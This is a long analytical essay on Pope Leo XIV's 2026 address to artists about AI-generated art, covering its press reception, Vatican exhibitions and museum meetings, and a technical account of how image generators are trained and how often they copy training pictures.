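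Leo's contrast is also lopsided, because he compared algorithms, which make pictures, with art, which artists make. An algorithm may have no sense of injustice, but a canvas has none either. *Guernica* can preserve such a sense because Picasso put his horror at a bombing into it and because viewers still respond. If a generated picture affected viewers in the same way, paragraph 122 would give no clear reason to deny that it also kept the spark alive in them. Leo would have to add that the spark must first have been in the maker, a plausible requirement that he didn't state in the encyclical or the speech.

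Leo could have drawn on two better ideas. For John Paul II in 1999, the spark was a share in God's creative wisdom, so it belonged to the artist and was about making things. The restlessness Leo had taken from Augustine a few minutes earlier belongs to someone who is searching. It is easier to argue that an image generator isn't searching for anything than that none of its pictures could ever keep a sense of injustice alive.

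An essay in Commonweal on paragraph 122 stays closer to the original meaning. The essayist stresses that Leo presented the three works as prophetic rather than beautiful or consoling, and calls the Ninth a deaf man's hymn to universal joy. The essayist also thinks art today is in more danger of evaporating than of being banned, which resembles Leo's point about censorship and homogenization. But if prophecy is the standard, most human artists will also struggle to meet it.

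### What Leo left out

Leo made no specific request of the artists, whereas earlier popes had wanted religious themes, messages of hope or attention to the poor. He told his guests what their art achieves when it resists flattening. He gave his alliance a purpose but set no terms for it, and he announced no commission, fund or further meeting. He also proposed no rule for AI companies or the Church, and gave no guidance on practical questions such as whether a parish should use a generated picture on its website.

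Paul VI had spoken of an alliance with artists, and Leo widened it to include cultural institutions. Museums can buy, commission and label works, so they would be useful partners for anyone who wants the public to know which art is human. Leo introduced the alliance with the words "for all these reasons", which refer to art as listening and the search for meaning as well as to AI.

Leo did not mention artists who use AI. He contrasted what artists make with what a machine generates, but an artist could combine the two by training a model on her own drawings, or by generating a hundred images and painting over one of them. Brian Eno, whom Wallpaper lists among the musicians in the 2026 pavilion, has been releasing music generated by software since the 1990s. His systems follow rules and are very different from today's generative AI, but they are still algorithms. Leo's speech leaves it unclear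 whether such music lacks the spark or gets it from Eno.

Leo also did not mention copyright, consent or pay. He came closest when he quoted his UNESCO address, which in English makes the promotion of education, science and culture depend on "improving the lives of men and women who are engaged in these activities". To illustrators who are losing commissions, that sounds like support for better working conditions.

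The Italian, *promuovere la vita dell'uomo e della donna, che ne sono protagonisti*, is much less specific. It means promoting the life of man and woman, who are the protagonists of education, science and culture. This could refer to everybody, and Catholics often use "promoting life" when they talk about protecting it from conception to natural death. Leo had also defended the sanctity of life at UNESCO, so the broad meaning is more likely.

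Even in English, the quotation does not oblige anyone to do anything. Someone could use it to argue for fair fees, but Leo did not make that argument. Illustrators who want to quote him to an AI company would find his January message more useful.

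## How the press, artists and the AI-art community received it

Many of the journalists who covered the October address seem to have worked from the pope's post on X rather than the speech. The post has the phrase "the spark of humanity", while the Vatican's English text has "the spark of the human". Scribner quoted the post at Axios, as did Miranda (2026) in *No eres tú*, an article for the Spanish-language technology site Hipertextual. The French report *Le pape Léon XIV met un stop net à l'art généré* (24matins, 2026) and Tom's Guide's *'Algorithms lack the spark of humanity'* also use the post's wording. Catholic sites mostly used the speech, which the Vatican put online the same day.

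The speech and the post gave different impressions of why Leo proposed the alliance. In the speech, he discussed the prison pavilion, Augustine, search engines and Paul VI before AI, and proposed the alliance "for all these reasons". In Miranda's translation of the post, the sentence about algorithms is followed directly by *por esta razón* ("for this reason") and the alliance. Someone who read only the post could fairly conclude that the Church wanted allies because of AI, so some of the exaggeration in the coverage began with the Vatican's abridgement.

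### An alliance "against AI"

Axios gave Scribner's article two headlines, one in which Leo calls on the Church "to ally with artists against AI" and another in which he wants artists and the Church "to fight back". Leo used neither phrase. He came closest when he praised art that "resists homogenization", and he said the alliance's purpose was "safeguarding what is human".

Scribner's own text is milder. He wrote that the alliance would protect human creativity "during an era of AI-generated content", and noted that Leo had acknowledged AI's potential benefits. He also reported that Leo had set up a Vatican commission in May to coordinate the Church's work on AI. In late September, Leo had told reporters to take recent warnings from AI researchers seriously, adding, "We can't sit back and pretend nothing is going to happen." This background helps explain the headlines, since a technology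 reporter would naturally see the address as the latest papal warning. But the earlier warnings were about AI's effects on society in general, and Leo didn't repeat them to the artists.

Tom's Guide, a consumer technology site, wrote that Leo "continues his anti-AI stance" and put "art" in quotation marks when referring to machine-made work. Its reporter, Scott Younker, praised the pope's "strong, welcome choices regarding artificial intelligence". The site also publishes a newsletter with tips on using AI tools, so it isn't hostile to the technology. But "anti-AI" describes Leo poorly, because he had written four months earlier that developers can share in God's act of creation.

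24matins went further in its headline, which said Leo had put a "stop net" (a flat stop) to AI art. He had asked people to distinguish human art from machine output, not to stop making either. The article itself is more accurate, explaining that he meant a difference in nature.

Other journalists treated the address as a matter of taste. Miranda told readers tired of AI images that many people, including the pope, were losing patience with the fad. *El Papa León XIV también está harto de las imágenes IA* (2026), from the Spanish news site Qué!, describes Leo as "fed up" with such images. But Leo never told the artists whether he liked any generated picture, and he put the ontological difference before the aesthetic one, so a person could admire a generated landscape and still agree with him.

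Miranda also illustrated his article with a picture generated by Grok, an AI system, and joked in the caption that Leo wouldn't like it. But by saying where the picture came from, Miranda did more or less what Leo had asked.

### Who protects whom

Leo's speech presented art as something that helps protect what is human, but several journalists instead described art as the thing that needs protection. Sosa's *Papa León XIV pide proteger el arte humano frente a la IA* (2026), in the Paraguayan daily ABC Color, reported that Leo had asked people to distinguish and safeguard human art as machine-made content spreads. Lee's article for Hyperallergic was headlined "Pope Leo Calls to Save Art From AI".

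The reversal is understandable, since an alliance with artists would presumably do something for them. But the speech offers none of the money, commissions or new laws that readers expecting a rescue would look for. AI also takes up less than a tenth of the speech, though Sosa described it as a message devoted to humanity's relationship with AI. That description fits the post better.

*Papa defende arte humana diante do avanço da inteligência artificial* (2026), in the Brazilian magazine IstoÉ, reports that the Church needs artists to face the challenges of AI. Leo said more broadly that the Church needs artists, "especially" in the age of AI, just after quoting Paul VI's much older reason, which was about preaching.

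Lee read the full speech and quoted it, but she still misunderstood parts of it. She linked homogenization to AI, whereas Leo had blamed technology and consumerism. She also wrote of "rising threats of censorship", although he seems to have thought of censorship as the older problem.

Three weeks later, Hyperallergic returned to the subject in *Vatican Exhibition Series Centers "Fundamentally Human" Art Over AI* (Nayyar, 2026). The article connected a Vatican exhibition series with what the site called Leo's message that AI models "lack the affective, relational and spiritual perspective" necessary to create art. The quoted words appear to come from paragraph 99 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, where Leo was explaining how people grow in wisdom. Hyperallergic added "necessary to create art", which is a reasonable inference from the encyclical and one Leo might well accept, though he didn't draw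 it himself.

Miranda combined the two texts more loosely. His article begins with the post on X and moves on to automated work, artificial consciousness and war. His subheading has Leo warning about the "labour, ethical and military" risks of AI. These topics come from the encyclical, but a reader could easily think the pope had raised them all on 2 October.

### The connection with Anthropic

Scribner and the French site 24matins both linked the address to New York Times reporting about Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, but they described that reporting very differently. Scribner wrote that Anthropic had been conferring with religious scholars to give Claude religious morals. According to 24matins, the company had tried to persuade the Vatican to reconsider its position on non-human consciousness, with little success so far. 24matins presented the address as a sign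 that the Vatican was holding firm despite pressure from AI companies.

The address is weak evidence for that. Leo did not mention consciousness or any company, and he had already written in May that AI systems feel neither joy nor pain. He had good reason to repeat his view of machines to artists, whether or not Anthropic had been lobbying anyone.

### Catholic and other Christian outlets

Catholic editors were more interested in what Leo had said about artists. Catholic Culture, an American site, began its report with his statement that the Church looks upon artists with "esteem, gratitude and hope". It then quoted his comparison between art and search engines at length, and covered AI last. It left out both the spark and the alliance, which were the focus of Axios's story.

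In Colombia, El Catolicismo ran a headline about art guarding "the spark of the human", without mentioning machines. The Austrian agency Kathpress had led with the pope's thanks to the Biennale artists.

InfoVaticana gave the best short summary. It reported that Leo wanted to renew the alliance with artists at a time of AI development and a risk of cultural flattening, and it correctly treated these as two separate concerns. It also printed a translation of the speech, so readers could check the summary. InfoVaticana is a conservative site that often criticises the Vatican, but its introduction to the speech is purely descriptive. It had an obvious opening for criticism, because Leo was thanking people for the Venice pavilions, one of which had included Maurizio Cattelan, the sculptor who showed John Paul II struck down by a meteorite.

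Perhaps conservatives found little to dislike in the speech. Leo argued that people and machines differ in kind, quoted a sainted pope and asked for no changes in churches. A conservative could object to the art the Vatican has been commissioning and still agree with everything he said about AI.

Outside the Catholic press, *Pope Leo XIV to Artists* (2026), in the American Christian magazine RELEVANT, combined the two approaches. Its headline is about the Church's need for artists, and the article opens with Leo distinguishing human art from AI. In *Papa Leone XIV e gli artisti*, on the Italian news site InfoOggi, Cundò (2026) describes Leo as reviving a "dialogue" with artists to defend humanity in the age of AI. "Dialogue" is a weaker word than Leo's "alliance", but it may be more accurate, since he set no terms for the alliance.

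### What artists and curators said

The curator Cristiana Perrella, artistic director of MACRO, a contemporary art museum in Rome, was among those who met Leo that day. Zazoom's *Perrella* (2026), an Italian aggregator's copy of a Vatican News interview, reports her view that doubt and error distinguish art from technology.

Perrella's argument differs slightly from Leo's, because she was talking about how people work, while he told the artists what machines lack. Her point is closer to his remark in the encyclical that people, unlike algorithms, can change through their errors. It has the advantage that a painter can recognise it without any theology. But error alone doesn't distinguish people from machines, because image generators also make mistakes, such as hands with six fingers. Doubt is the more promising half of her answer, since an artist may look at an accident, wonder whether it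 is better than what she had planned, and keep it.

Perrella was a guest speaking to her host's news service on the day of the visit, so a hostile reply was unlikely. She is also a curator, so her view can't be taken to represent those of the artists who attended.

Lee wrote that Patti Smith's sound installation for the Vatican's 2026 pavilion reminded audiences of the importance of their own intellect, "not an artificially generated one", and that this sentiment appeared to resonate with Leo. Smith had inaugurated the pavilion in May, five months before the address. Lee's description is an interpretation of the installation and doesn't show what Smith thought of the pope's argument.

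It is unclear whether any artists' union, guild or copyright campaign responded to the address, and their general positions on AI don't show what they thought of it. The illustrators who answered the Association of Illustrators' survey wanted AI companies to ask permission, which Leo did not mention. They also wanted labels, which would help people make the distinction he called urgent. But an illustrator can want both without believing in an ontological difference. One who uses an image generator for rough sketches and considers the results art could still object that the company trained it on her work without asking.

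### A newsletter about image generators

The AI-art community had more reason than most to object to the address, because Leo's argument implies that its members' pictures may not be art. It is hard to establish how they reacted. *Pope Leo XIV is not a fan of AI-generated art* (2026) appeared in gen-ai.news, a twice-weekly newsletter on generative image and video tools and one of the news sources closest to that community. The piece summarised an article from the technology site TechCrunch.

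The newsletter was respectful and said Leo's remarks would probably carry weight in Catholic intellectual and cultural circles and might resonate more widely. It did not argue that an image generator is a tool like a camera, that a person writes the request, or that the Church has no special authority to decide what counts as art.

Unlike most journalists, the newsletter also noted that Leo based his criticism on ontology, while artists and labour advocates usually raise practical concerns about money and copyright. It pointed out that, for Leo, the distinction therefore holds however convincing or polished the picture is.

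However, the newsletter gave better reasons for his position than he had. It explained that image generators work through pattern recognition and probability, without "intention, lived experience, or genuine creative will", and that art carries something intrinsic to human consciousness. Leo said nothing to the artists about intention, will or consciousness. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* and his encyclical contain some of these ideas, but in October he used "the spark" in their place. The newsletter also called his words "a written statement", although he was speaking to artists.

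The newsletter's wording is also awkward for Leo. Like many people, it calls the pictures "AI-generated art" even while reporting his view that art and machine output differ in kind. Tom's Guide avoided this only by using quotation marks. If people already call such pictures art in ordinary English, Leo is asking them to change how they speak as well as how they label things.

One polite newsletter is very weak evidence of what the AI-art community thought. It reports on the tools and was summarising someone else's article, so it had little reason to criticise the pope. Posts by individual users would be more revealing, but even a few hundred would come from people who cared enough to respond publicly, and most people who make pictures with AI probably never heard of the speech.

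### Giuliano on the guardian of the human

In her e-flux essay of 11 November 2026, Giuliano focused more on what the Church has wanted from artists when it says it needs them than on whether Leo was right about machines. She summarised the address accurately, writing that homogenization is a danger in an age of technology and "hyper-consumption", and that culture and art can safeguard the human spark only when they are authentic.

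She traced "The Church needs you" to Paul VI's homily of 1964. She wrote that his reasoning was precise: artists can give form to mystery "without dispelling it", which makes them useful to a Church that has to make the invisible accessible. But she found it more striking that Paul VI also admitted the Church's failures towards artists in that homily, an admission Leo left out when he quoted the request for help.

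Giuliano's main argument starts from another part of the homily, Paul VI's unease about art that seemed to threaten the integrity of the human. She wrote that the Church considered itself the guardian of that integrity. In her view, the Church hoped artists would find new ways to express the faith but was not necessarily asking them to question its idea of a human being. On this reading, the Church's offer gives artists much more freedom to find new forms than to disagree with that idea.

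The homily supports her view well, since Paul VI also expected artists to come to the Church for their themes. By 1973 he was more flexible and thought the Church should study modern artists' work. That is hard to do properly if the Church already knows everything it could learn about people from the work.

Leo's address has the same tension. An alliance "for safeguarding what is human" makes sense only if the allies have some idea of what that is, and the Church certainly has one. Yet Leo also described art as a way for the Church to learn about humanity's wounds and aspirations. These two roles are compatible as long as artists and the Church broadly agree, but they would conflict if, say, an artist made a serious and moving work in favour of merging human bodies with machines. Leo argues against such merging in the encyclical from which he took the spark. He didn't say whether the Church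 would listen to such an artist or defend what is human against her.

### Faith and ownership

Giuliano then set the appeal in a longer history. In her account, the Second Vatican Council substantially reformulated the Church's claim to be universal and opened more dialogue with a modern world that Christianity had helped to shape. When Paul VI opened the Council's third session in September 1964, four months after his homily to artists, he returned to the pope's special authority, which rests on Christ's words to Peter in the Gospel of Matthew, "on this rock I will build my Church".

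Giuliano thinks the rock has had two main meanings. It can stand for an act of faith, which she describes as a relationship with something that nobody can guarantee, possess or produce alone. It can also stand for the foundation of an institution that has outlived empires and built continuity and belonging "through forms of ownership". She argues that the Church has never settled which meaning is right, and that the question returns in each generation and religious tradition.

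She applies this to the last two popes. Francis, a Jesuit, took his name from Francis of Assisi, who radically renounced property. Leo belongs to an order that follows Augustine, whose theology of grace challenged the idea that individuals are self-sufficient. But Leo took his name from Leo XIII, who defended private property. So Giuliano's distinction doesn't neatly separate the two popes.

In practice, the Church has often combined the two. Paul VI built his museum of modern religious art from gifts. Giving may have been an act of faith for the donors, but it also greatly benefited the institution that now owns the works.

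The distinction is also useful in the dispute over AI. Illustrators who sue AI companies argue that they own their pictures and that the companies needed to ask before using them. Leo was defending something that no individual can own or license. An artist may care about both, but only the ownership argument will help her in court.

### Other Catholic arguments for living artists

It is unclear whether anyone in the Vatican answered Giuliano. Two Catholic magazines published articles on supporting artists within a week of her essay, but they were probably not replies to it. The first, a long feature in the American Jesuit magazine America, came out only a day later and must have been in preparation for some time. McCabe (2026), in *Can the Catholic Church recover its historic role as a patron*, argued that encountering God through art is "an essential part of our present, living faith", as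 well as of the Church's past. She wrote that the artists in her article believe art will help both the Church and the world to keep finding hope. Her headline presupposes that the Church has lost its role as a patron, while Leo's talk of renewing an alliance is more tactful about this.

On 16 November, the Catholic Herald's *Giving sacred art a future* (2026) argued that the future of sacred art depends on whether Catholics are willing to believe in living artists, nurture their creativity and make their work part of "our spiritual and cultural inheritance".

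Neither of these arguments depends on a theory about machines. A parish that wants a living painter to make its altarpiece has reason to pay her even if an image generator can make art. Acting on these arguments would also require more of the Church than Leo asked for, since believing in artists and nurturing them takes time and usually money.

But the Catholic Herald's hope for an inheritance also raises Giuliano's concern about ownership again, because an inheritance belongs to someone, and here "our" means Catholics. Many artists would be delighted to have their work hang in a church for centuries. Others might first want to know whether the Church would still keep their work if it portrayed human beings in a way the Church didn't recognise.

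## Exhibitions and meetings around the appeal, May to December 2026

Leo announced no new project when he spoke to the artists on 2 October, but his culture department already had an exhibition open in Venice, a gallery near St Peter's Basilica and a series of shows at Catholic universities on four continents. Each required decisions about whom to invite, what to show and who would pay, so they are probably a better guide than the speech to what the alliance means in practice.

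### The Venice pavilion

The Vatican's pavilion at the 2026 Venice Biennale, "The Ear is the Eye of the Soul", ran from 9 May to 22 November. The Dicastery for Culture and Education's press release *Il Padiglione della Santa Sede “L’orecchio è l’occhio dell’anima”* (2026) lists 24 artists and groups who made new works for the pavilion in response to Hildegard of Bingen. Hans Ulrich Obrist, artistic director of the Serpentine gallery in London, and Ben Vickers, who had founded its arts technology department, curated the pavilion. They worked with Soundwalk Collective, a sound art duo.

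Hildegard was a healer and visionary as well as a composer, and in 2012 Benedict XVI named her a Doctor of the Church, a title for saints whose teaching the Church especially values. La Biennale di Venezia's *Holy See*, the official description of the pavilion, says she understood sound as knowledge and as a bridge between body and world, so she suited an exhibition in which people would mostly listen. The pavilion's slowness was as much the idea of the late Koyo Kouoh as the Church's. Kouoh, who conceived the 2026 Biennale as a whole, had asked for a slower pace and quieter registers.

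Most of the artists' work was in the garden of a seventeenth-century Carmelite convent. Visitors booked in advance and wandered through it with headphones on, listening to pieces by 20 composers, musicians and poets. Harris (2026), in *Sound-based Holy See pavilion opens at Venice Biennale*, reports that the tracks ran smoothly into one another, so a composition by Brian Eno could give way to Patti Smith's poetry. Soundwalk Collective also built an instrument for the garden that turned the plants' electrical activity and the faint sounds of wind, water, insects and soil into music that kept changing.

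In an interview with the art newspaper Arts of the Working Class, the curators said they had chosen sound because people can experience it directly. They thought visual art in the garden would have involved "too many mediating factors". They also said that artists' ideas come from dreams, visions, conversations and lived experience, and sometimes in the shower. This fits Leo's view that authentic art begins in a restless heart, although visitors listening on headphones can't tell from the sound where an idea came from.

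The second site was a church complex across the city, in the Castello district, that builders were still restoring. The curators turned it into a modern version of a scriptorium, the monastery room where people copied and illustrated books. It held a library of Hildegard's writings in several languages, artist's books by Ilda David' and a new monastic structure by three architecture practices. Nuns from Hildegard's abbey contributed their sung liturgy. The film-maker Alexander Kluge filled three rooms with a twelve-part installation of films and images, which he finished shortly before he died in March at 94.

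The bank Intesa Sanpaolo, which had sponsored the prison pavilion two years earlier, was again the main partner. The Portuguese construction and engineering group dstgroup and the art services company HENI also supported the project.

Critics liked the Holy See pavilion. Whitewall's *Why the Holy See Pavilion Is the Quiet Revelation* praises it as "quietly transformative", and Harris (2026), in *A modern Tower of Babel?*, wrote that it had opened to critical acclaim. The Tablet's *‘Most poets have other jobs’* (2026) calls it the "widely acknowledged best offering" at the Biennale, but The Tablet is a Catholic weekly and the praise introduces an interview with Cardinal Tolentino de Mendonça, who was responsible for the pavilion. The University of Rochester, whose musicologist Honey Meconi advised the organisers on Hildegard, noted that The New York Times had included it among eight pavilions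 that had the Biennale "buzzing", which is a sign of interest more than of quality.

### Conciliazione 5

The culture department also runs Conciliazione 5, the gallery near St Peter's that opened in 2025. In spring 2026 it showed a painting George Rouy made for the space, together with a sound work. According to Harris, the Vatican's website presented the painting as something to read like a text, with layers showing through one another as on a reused manuscript.

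Conciliazione 5 gives the Vatican somewhere to show living artists between Biennales. Rouy and the two artists the department has named for 2027, Yan Pei-Ming and Vivian Suter, are all painters, so the gallery may be the part of the Vatican's programme closest to the kind of work image generators imitate.

### The Catholic Universities Art Triennial

In August 2026 the department announced the Catholic Universities Art Triennial, or Art Cut, a series of exhibitions all titled "Exercises in Empathy". Smithsonian magazine's *Following Pope Leo XIV’s Encyclical, the Vatican Announces a New Art Triennial* reports more than 100 artists and seven host cities: Rio de Janeiro, Bogotá, Boston, Lisbon, Luanda, Milan and Santiago. The series began in Rio on 27 August, and each show was to last two or three months. The chief curator is Nuno Crespo, dean of the arts school at the Catholic University of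 Portugal.

Many of the artists were already well known. Anna Maria Maiolino led the exhibition in Rio, and the video artist Korakrit Arunanondchai was among nearly two dozen artists in Santiago. The largest show, in Lisbon, included the photographer William Eggleston and the artist Martha Rosler. Nayyar also names Arthur Jafa and Mona Hatoum. When Cristiano Grisogoni of the culture department first mentioned the triennial in May, he said students would contribute too, but the later publicity was mostly about professionals.

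The series' end date is unclear. Grisogoni expected the works to reach Venice early in 2027, and Smithsonian magazine places the final exhibition there that year. Catholic Culture's *Vatican announces series of contemporary art exhibitions at universities* says the series will end in February 2028. All three could be right if the Venice exhibition opens in 2027 and runs until February 2028, or the department may have changed its plans.

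The organisers presented the triennial as a response to *Magnifica Humanitas*. Nayyar connects it to Leo's statement that AI systems don't understand what they produce. According to Smithsonian magazine, the title refers directly to the encyclical, in which Leo wrote that AI can "simulate empathy". Tolentino de Mendonça said that people were handing over many processes, even emotional ones, to algorithms, and that reaffirming human empathy had therefore become an act of hope.

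The triennial can't have started as a reply to the published encyclical, because Grisogoni's remarks appeared on 7 May, eight days before Leo signed the text and more than two weeks before the Vatican published it. By then the department had seven universities in mind. It may have known what was in the draft, or it may have added the link with AI to a project it wanted anyway. The second explanation seems more likely, because several of the works are much older than the encyclical.

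In Lisbon, for example, the organisers showed a 2013 sculpture by Vanderlei Lopes and a 2019 work by Julião Sarmento. Neither artist can have been responding to Leo. The curators responded through the works they selected and how they presented them, as is normal for a themed exhibition.

The triennial also seems to set a theme without excluding AI. Smithsonian magazine, Catholic Culture and Boston College all describe a theme and mention no rule about how artists must make their work, though Hyperallergic's headline, which has the Vatican centring "fundamentally human" art "over AI", could suggest a ban. The department's full terms may be stricter. If they aren't, a curator could accept a video made partly with AI, provided it related to empathy.

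### Boston College, work by work

Boston College, a Jesuit university and the only North American host, held its exhibition in a room of its Burns Library from 23 September to 15 November. The organisers chose the subtitle "Accompaniment" because they wanted a distinctively Jesuit theme. In Boston College's *Empathy and accompaniment* (2026), the priest and theologian James Keenan explains accompaniment as meeting other people and walking with them instead of treating them with scorn or suspicion. Sheila Gallagher, an artist who teaches at the college, co-curated the exhibition.

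Artdaily's *Boston College selected to present "Exercises in Empathy" global exhibition* (2026) describes most of the works. Lisa Elmaleh showed nine large-format photographs from "Promised Land/Tierra Prometida", her series about the border between the United States and Mexico. They portray asylum seekers and the people who give them food, shelter and medical care. Elmaleh volunteered with aid organisations while taking the photographs.

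Sidival Fila, a Franciscan friar who makes abstract compositions from old and discarded linen, silk, cotton and brocade, contributed two "paintings" and five sculptures. One belongs to a series called *Sindoni*, Italian for "shrouds". Centore found a subtle ecological message in it in *Catholic Universities Art Triennial exhibit brings imaginative empathy to Boston*. Sonia Gomes, who had also taken part in the prison pavilion, showed 11 fabric works. She twists, stretches and bundles cloth and found objects into knotty sculptures. She also made a new version of an earlier installation for the room.

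Jeremy Frey, a Passamaquoddy basket maker, harvests his own materials and weaves them with techniques inherited from his ancestors. The exhibition included his baskets, a flat weaving and a video called "Ash".

The other videos included "Mary's Day", a 1965 documentary that shows a pop-art procession at the Los Angeles college where Corita Kent taught. In "Final Meals", the collective Lucky Pierre prepares last meals that death row prisoners in Texas requested and films people eating them. The collective also planned to cook with volunteers on 27 October for members of the college who work with prisoners. "RISE" is an experimental short film from 2018 by Bárbara Wagner and Benjamin de Burca.

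None of these descriptions mentions AI. The exhibition supports the case for human art mainly by showing work that required someone to be somewhere or handle something. Elmaleh's photographs matter partly because she met the people in them, whereas a generated picture of a nun at the border would not record a real person. This is a good argument for documentary photography, but it helps illustrators less, because their clients often want pictures of things that never happened. Fila's cloth and Frey's baskets also face little competition from image generators, which don't make physical objects.

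Gallagher hoped the exhibition would show how artists can help in "protecting the human spirit". She said this about a month before Leo proposed an alliance to safeguard what is human, so some of the Church's partners were already describing their work in similar terms.

### The museum directors, 10 October

Leo also met other people from the cultural world in 2026. The Holy See Press Office's *Audience with a group of writers* (2026) records a meeting on 24 June for the centenary of the Vatican's publishing house. In October he thanked donors from Louisiana who support the Vatican Museums, according to Catholic Culture's *Beauty opens us to God’s gifts, Pope tells donors to Vatican Museums*. The 10 October meeting was probably the most important for the alliance, because it brought him together with the heads of major cultural institutions.

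His guests were members of the Bizot Group, an association of museums that organise large exhibitions. Taco Dibbits of the Rijksmuseum in Amsterdam chairs the group. *Pope Leo XIV addresses international museum directors at the Vatican* (Harris, 2026) lists Tristram Hunt of the Victoria and Albert Museum in London and Max Hollein of the Metropolitan Museum in New York among those present. *Le pape Léon XIV a reçu au Vatican les directeurs* (Harris, 2026) lists the heads of the Louvre, the Centre Pompidou, the Musée d'Orsay and the fine arts museum in Lyon among the French guests. Barbara Jatta represented the Vatican Museums, according to *Papst trifft Direktoren weltberühmter Museen* (Kathpress).

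The group had chosen "Materiality" as its theme, and Leo XIV (2026) built his short greeting around it in *Partecipanti al Meeting dei Direttori dei Musei di tutto il mondo*. He called matter a gift that artists transform and give to others in turn, and quoted Francis's description of Jesus as a craftsman who worked with his hands. He said matter can also take the shape of an artist's idea and give "body or sound" to emotions, dreams and words. He added that it preserves memory, so people today can find the wisdom of the past in museum objects.

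Leo defines art in this greeting as shaping matter in imitation of God's work, which is close to John Paul II's idea of the craftsman. The reference to matter does little to exclude machines, since Leo counts sound as matter and anyone can print a generated picture on canvas.

Leo congratulated the directors on guarding a heritage that belongs to all humanity. He did not mention AI, although a hurried reader of Harris's report on the meeting might think he had repeated his warning there, because Harris quoted the October address at length. Nor did he mention the alliance with cultural institutions that he had said eight days earlier the Church wanted. It was only a greeting, and the group had set the subject, but it was an obvious opportunity to explain what he wanted from museums.

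Leo also told the directors that the Church has understood art as a way of proclaiming the Gospel through beauty. On 2 October he had stressed how much the Church learns by listening to artists. The Church can do both, but artists who came to be heard may be less interested in the proclamation. Hunt called the message "refreshingly confident" and different from the usual commentary, and Hollein said that Leo had spoken profoundly.

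### The Vatican's own use of AI

In November 2024, six months before Leo's election, the Vatican launched an AI-generated digital model of St Peter's Basilica, developed with Microsoft. Harris reported at the time that the work also revealed conservation problems in the church.

This doesn't conflict with Leo's appeal, because the model records a building that human architects designed and nobody offers it as a new work of art. Leo called AI a valuable tool in his encyclical, and finding damage in an old church seems to be a good example of what he meant. At most, he might object to people treating the model as a substitute for the stone, given what he told the museum directors about matter.

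The artists in the Vatican's Venice pavilion included Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst, a married couple whom Ocula describes as known for their influential work with AI. Their Serpentine exhibition, *The Call*, was about new ways of creating AI models that sing like a choir. It is unclear whether they used AI in their piece for the Vatican. But the culture department evidently didn't see their work with AI as a reason to exclude them, and Leo presumably included them when he thanked artists for their work on the pavilion.

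Leo left open in his speech whether work that an artist makes with an algorithm can have the spark. The department invited Herndon and Dryhurst, which suggests that it thinks such work can, or that it had not considered the question.

In the press release, the department followed its description of the garden instrument with Leo's remark that algorithms tend to repeat what "works". But the instrument must have used an algorithm too, in the sense of a set of rules for turning the plants' signals into sound. The department was probably thinking of the algorithms that choose what people see online.

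### Plans after the address

The department announced its 2027 plans for Conciliazione 5 and the triennial before Leo spoke on 2 October. It is unclear whether the address has led to new money or commissions for artists, or to guidance on AI images in churches.

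## Is there a difference in kind between art and machine output?

Leo XIV based his claim about art partly on a description of the machine, which he said works by "statistical calculation based on millions of images created by others". Anyone can check that description without first deciding what art is.

### How an image generator makes a picture

Microsoft's image generator Lens is a good example because its makers explained in detail how they built it. *Lens* (Microsoft Lens Team, 2026) reports that the model matches or beats several larger generators on standard tests.

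The team began with pictures from public and private sources, including posters, slides and some images made by software. Filters removed near-duplicates and images that were broken, blurred, watermarked, pornographic or had a low automatic beauty score. About 800 million pictures remained. GPT-4.1, a language model, then wrote a caption for each one, averaging 109 words.

A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels consists of about 3.1 million numbers, one each for red, green and blue in every pixel. The essay *Generative modelling in latent space* (2025) points out that people can't perceive most of this information, so it makes sense to compress the picture first. Lens uses compression software from the company Black Forest Labs to describe the picture as a grid of 4,096 squares with 128 numbers each. That makes 524,288 numbers, a sixth of the original.

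In training, the computer mixes a compressed picture with random numbers, called noise, in a random proportion. It gives the mixture and the picture's caption to a network, a mathematical function with 3.8 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters. If x is the compressed picture, ε the noise and t the share of noise, the mixture is (1 − t)x + tε, and the network has to predict ε − x, the noise minus the picture.

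If one of the 524,288 numbers is 0.8 in the picture, the noise is −0.4 and the mixture is three-quarters noise, the network receives 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × (−0.4) = −0.1. The right answer is −0.4 − 0.8 = −1.2. If the network predicts −1.0, the squared error is 0.2², or 0.04. The computer averages these errors over many numbers and pictures, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the average smaller. In the first phase of training, the team ran 400,000 rounds with 3,072 pictures in each, so each picture came up once or twice on average.

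To make a new picture, the computer starts with pure noise. If someone types "a harbour at dawn", another language model, GPT-5.5, first expands this into a detailed description by default. The network then predicts the difference between noise and picture, and the computer removes part of it. They do this 20 times. With equal steps and perfect predictions, the number in the example would rise from −0.4 to 0.8 in steps of 0.06.

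But this time no original picture exists. The network predicts from patterns it learned in training, so different noise leads to a different harbour. Over the 20 steps it computes about 10.5 million values. The software also makes predictions without the caption, which it uses to make the picture follow the words more closely, and counting these doubles the total. Finally, the compression software turns the result back into pixels. The whole process takes about three seconds on one high-end chip.

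### What Leo's description leaves out

"Statistical" is a fair word, since training consists of reducing an average error. "Millions" is, if anything, too low, and "created by others" is mostly fair, although some of the pictures came from software.

Lens doesn't look anything up in its training pictures when it makes a new one, though the phrase could still mislead people into imagining a collage. At two bytes per parameter, the network has fewer than ten bytes for each training picture, which is less than it takes to store the word "photograph". It can't have kept them all, so it must mainly store what many pictures have in common, such as how boats look or how light falls on water.

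Leo's description to the artists also left out feedback. After the main training, the Lens team had GPT-4.1 write 8,406 requests and a list of criteria for judging the results. The network produced more than 200,000 pictures, another language model scored them, and the team used the scores to improve the network. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a similar stage for a Chinese generator, with separate scores for beauty, portrait quality and how closely the pictures followed instructions. The Qwen Team also used human preferences and complaints from users. The output therefore depends on people's taste as well as their pictures. In his encyclical, Leo had written of "statistical adaptation based on data and feedback", which is more accurate than what he told the artists.

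Even an accurate description of how the machine works wouldn't prove a difference in kind. One could truthfully describe Picasso's brain as electrical and chemical signals shaped by millions of earlier sights, but nobody would conclude from this that *Guernica* means nothing. Leo needs a further reason to think that a statistical calculation can't be the work of someone who means something.

### How often generators copy

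Image generators sometimes reproduce a training picture almost exactly, which researchers call memorisation. In an early study, *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion, a popular generator trained on about 160 million pictures. They took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated training pictures and generated 500 pictures from each caption, 175 million in all. When at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical to each other, they suspected a copy and looked for the original.

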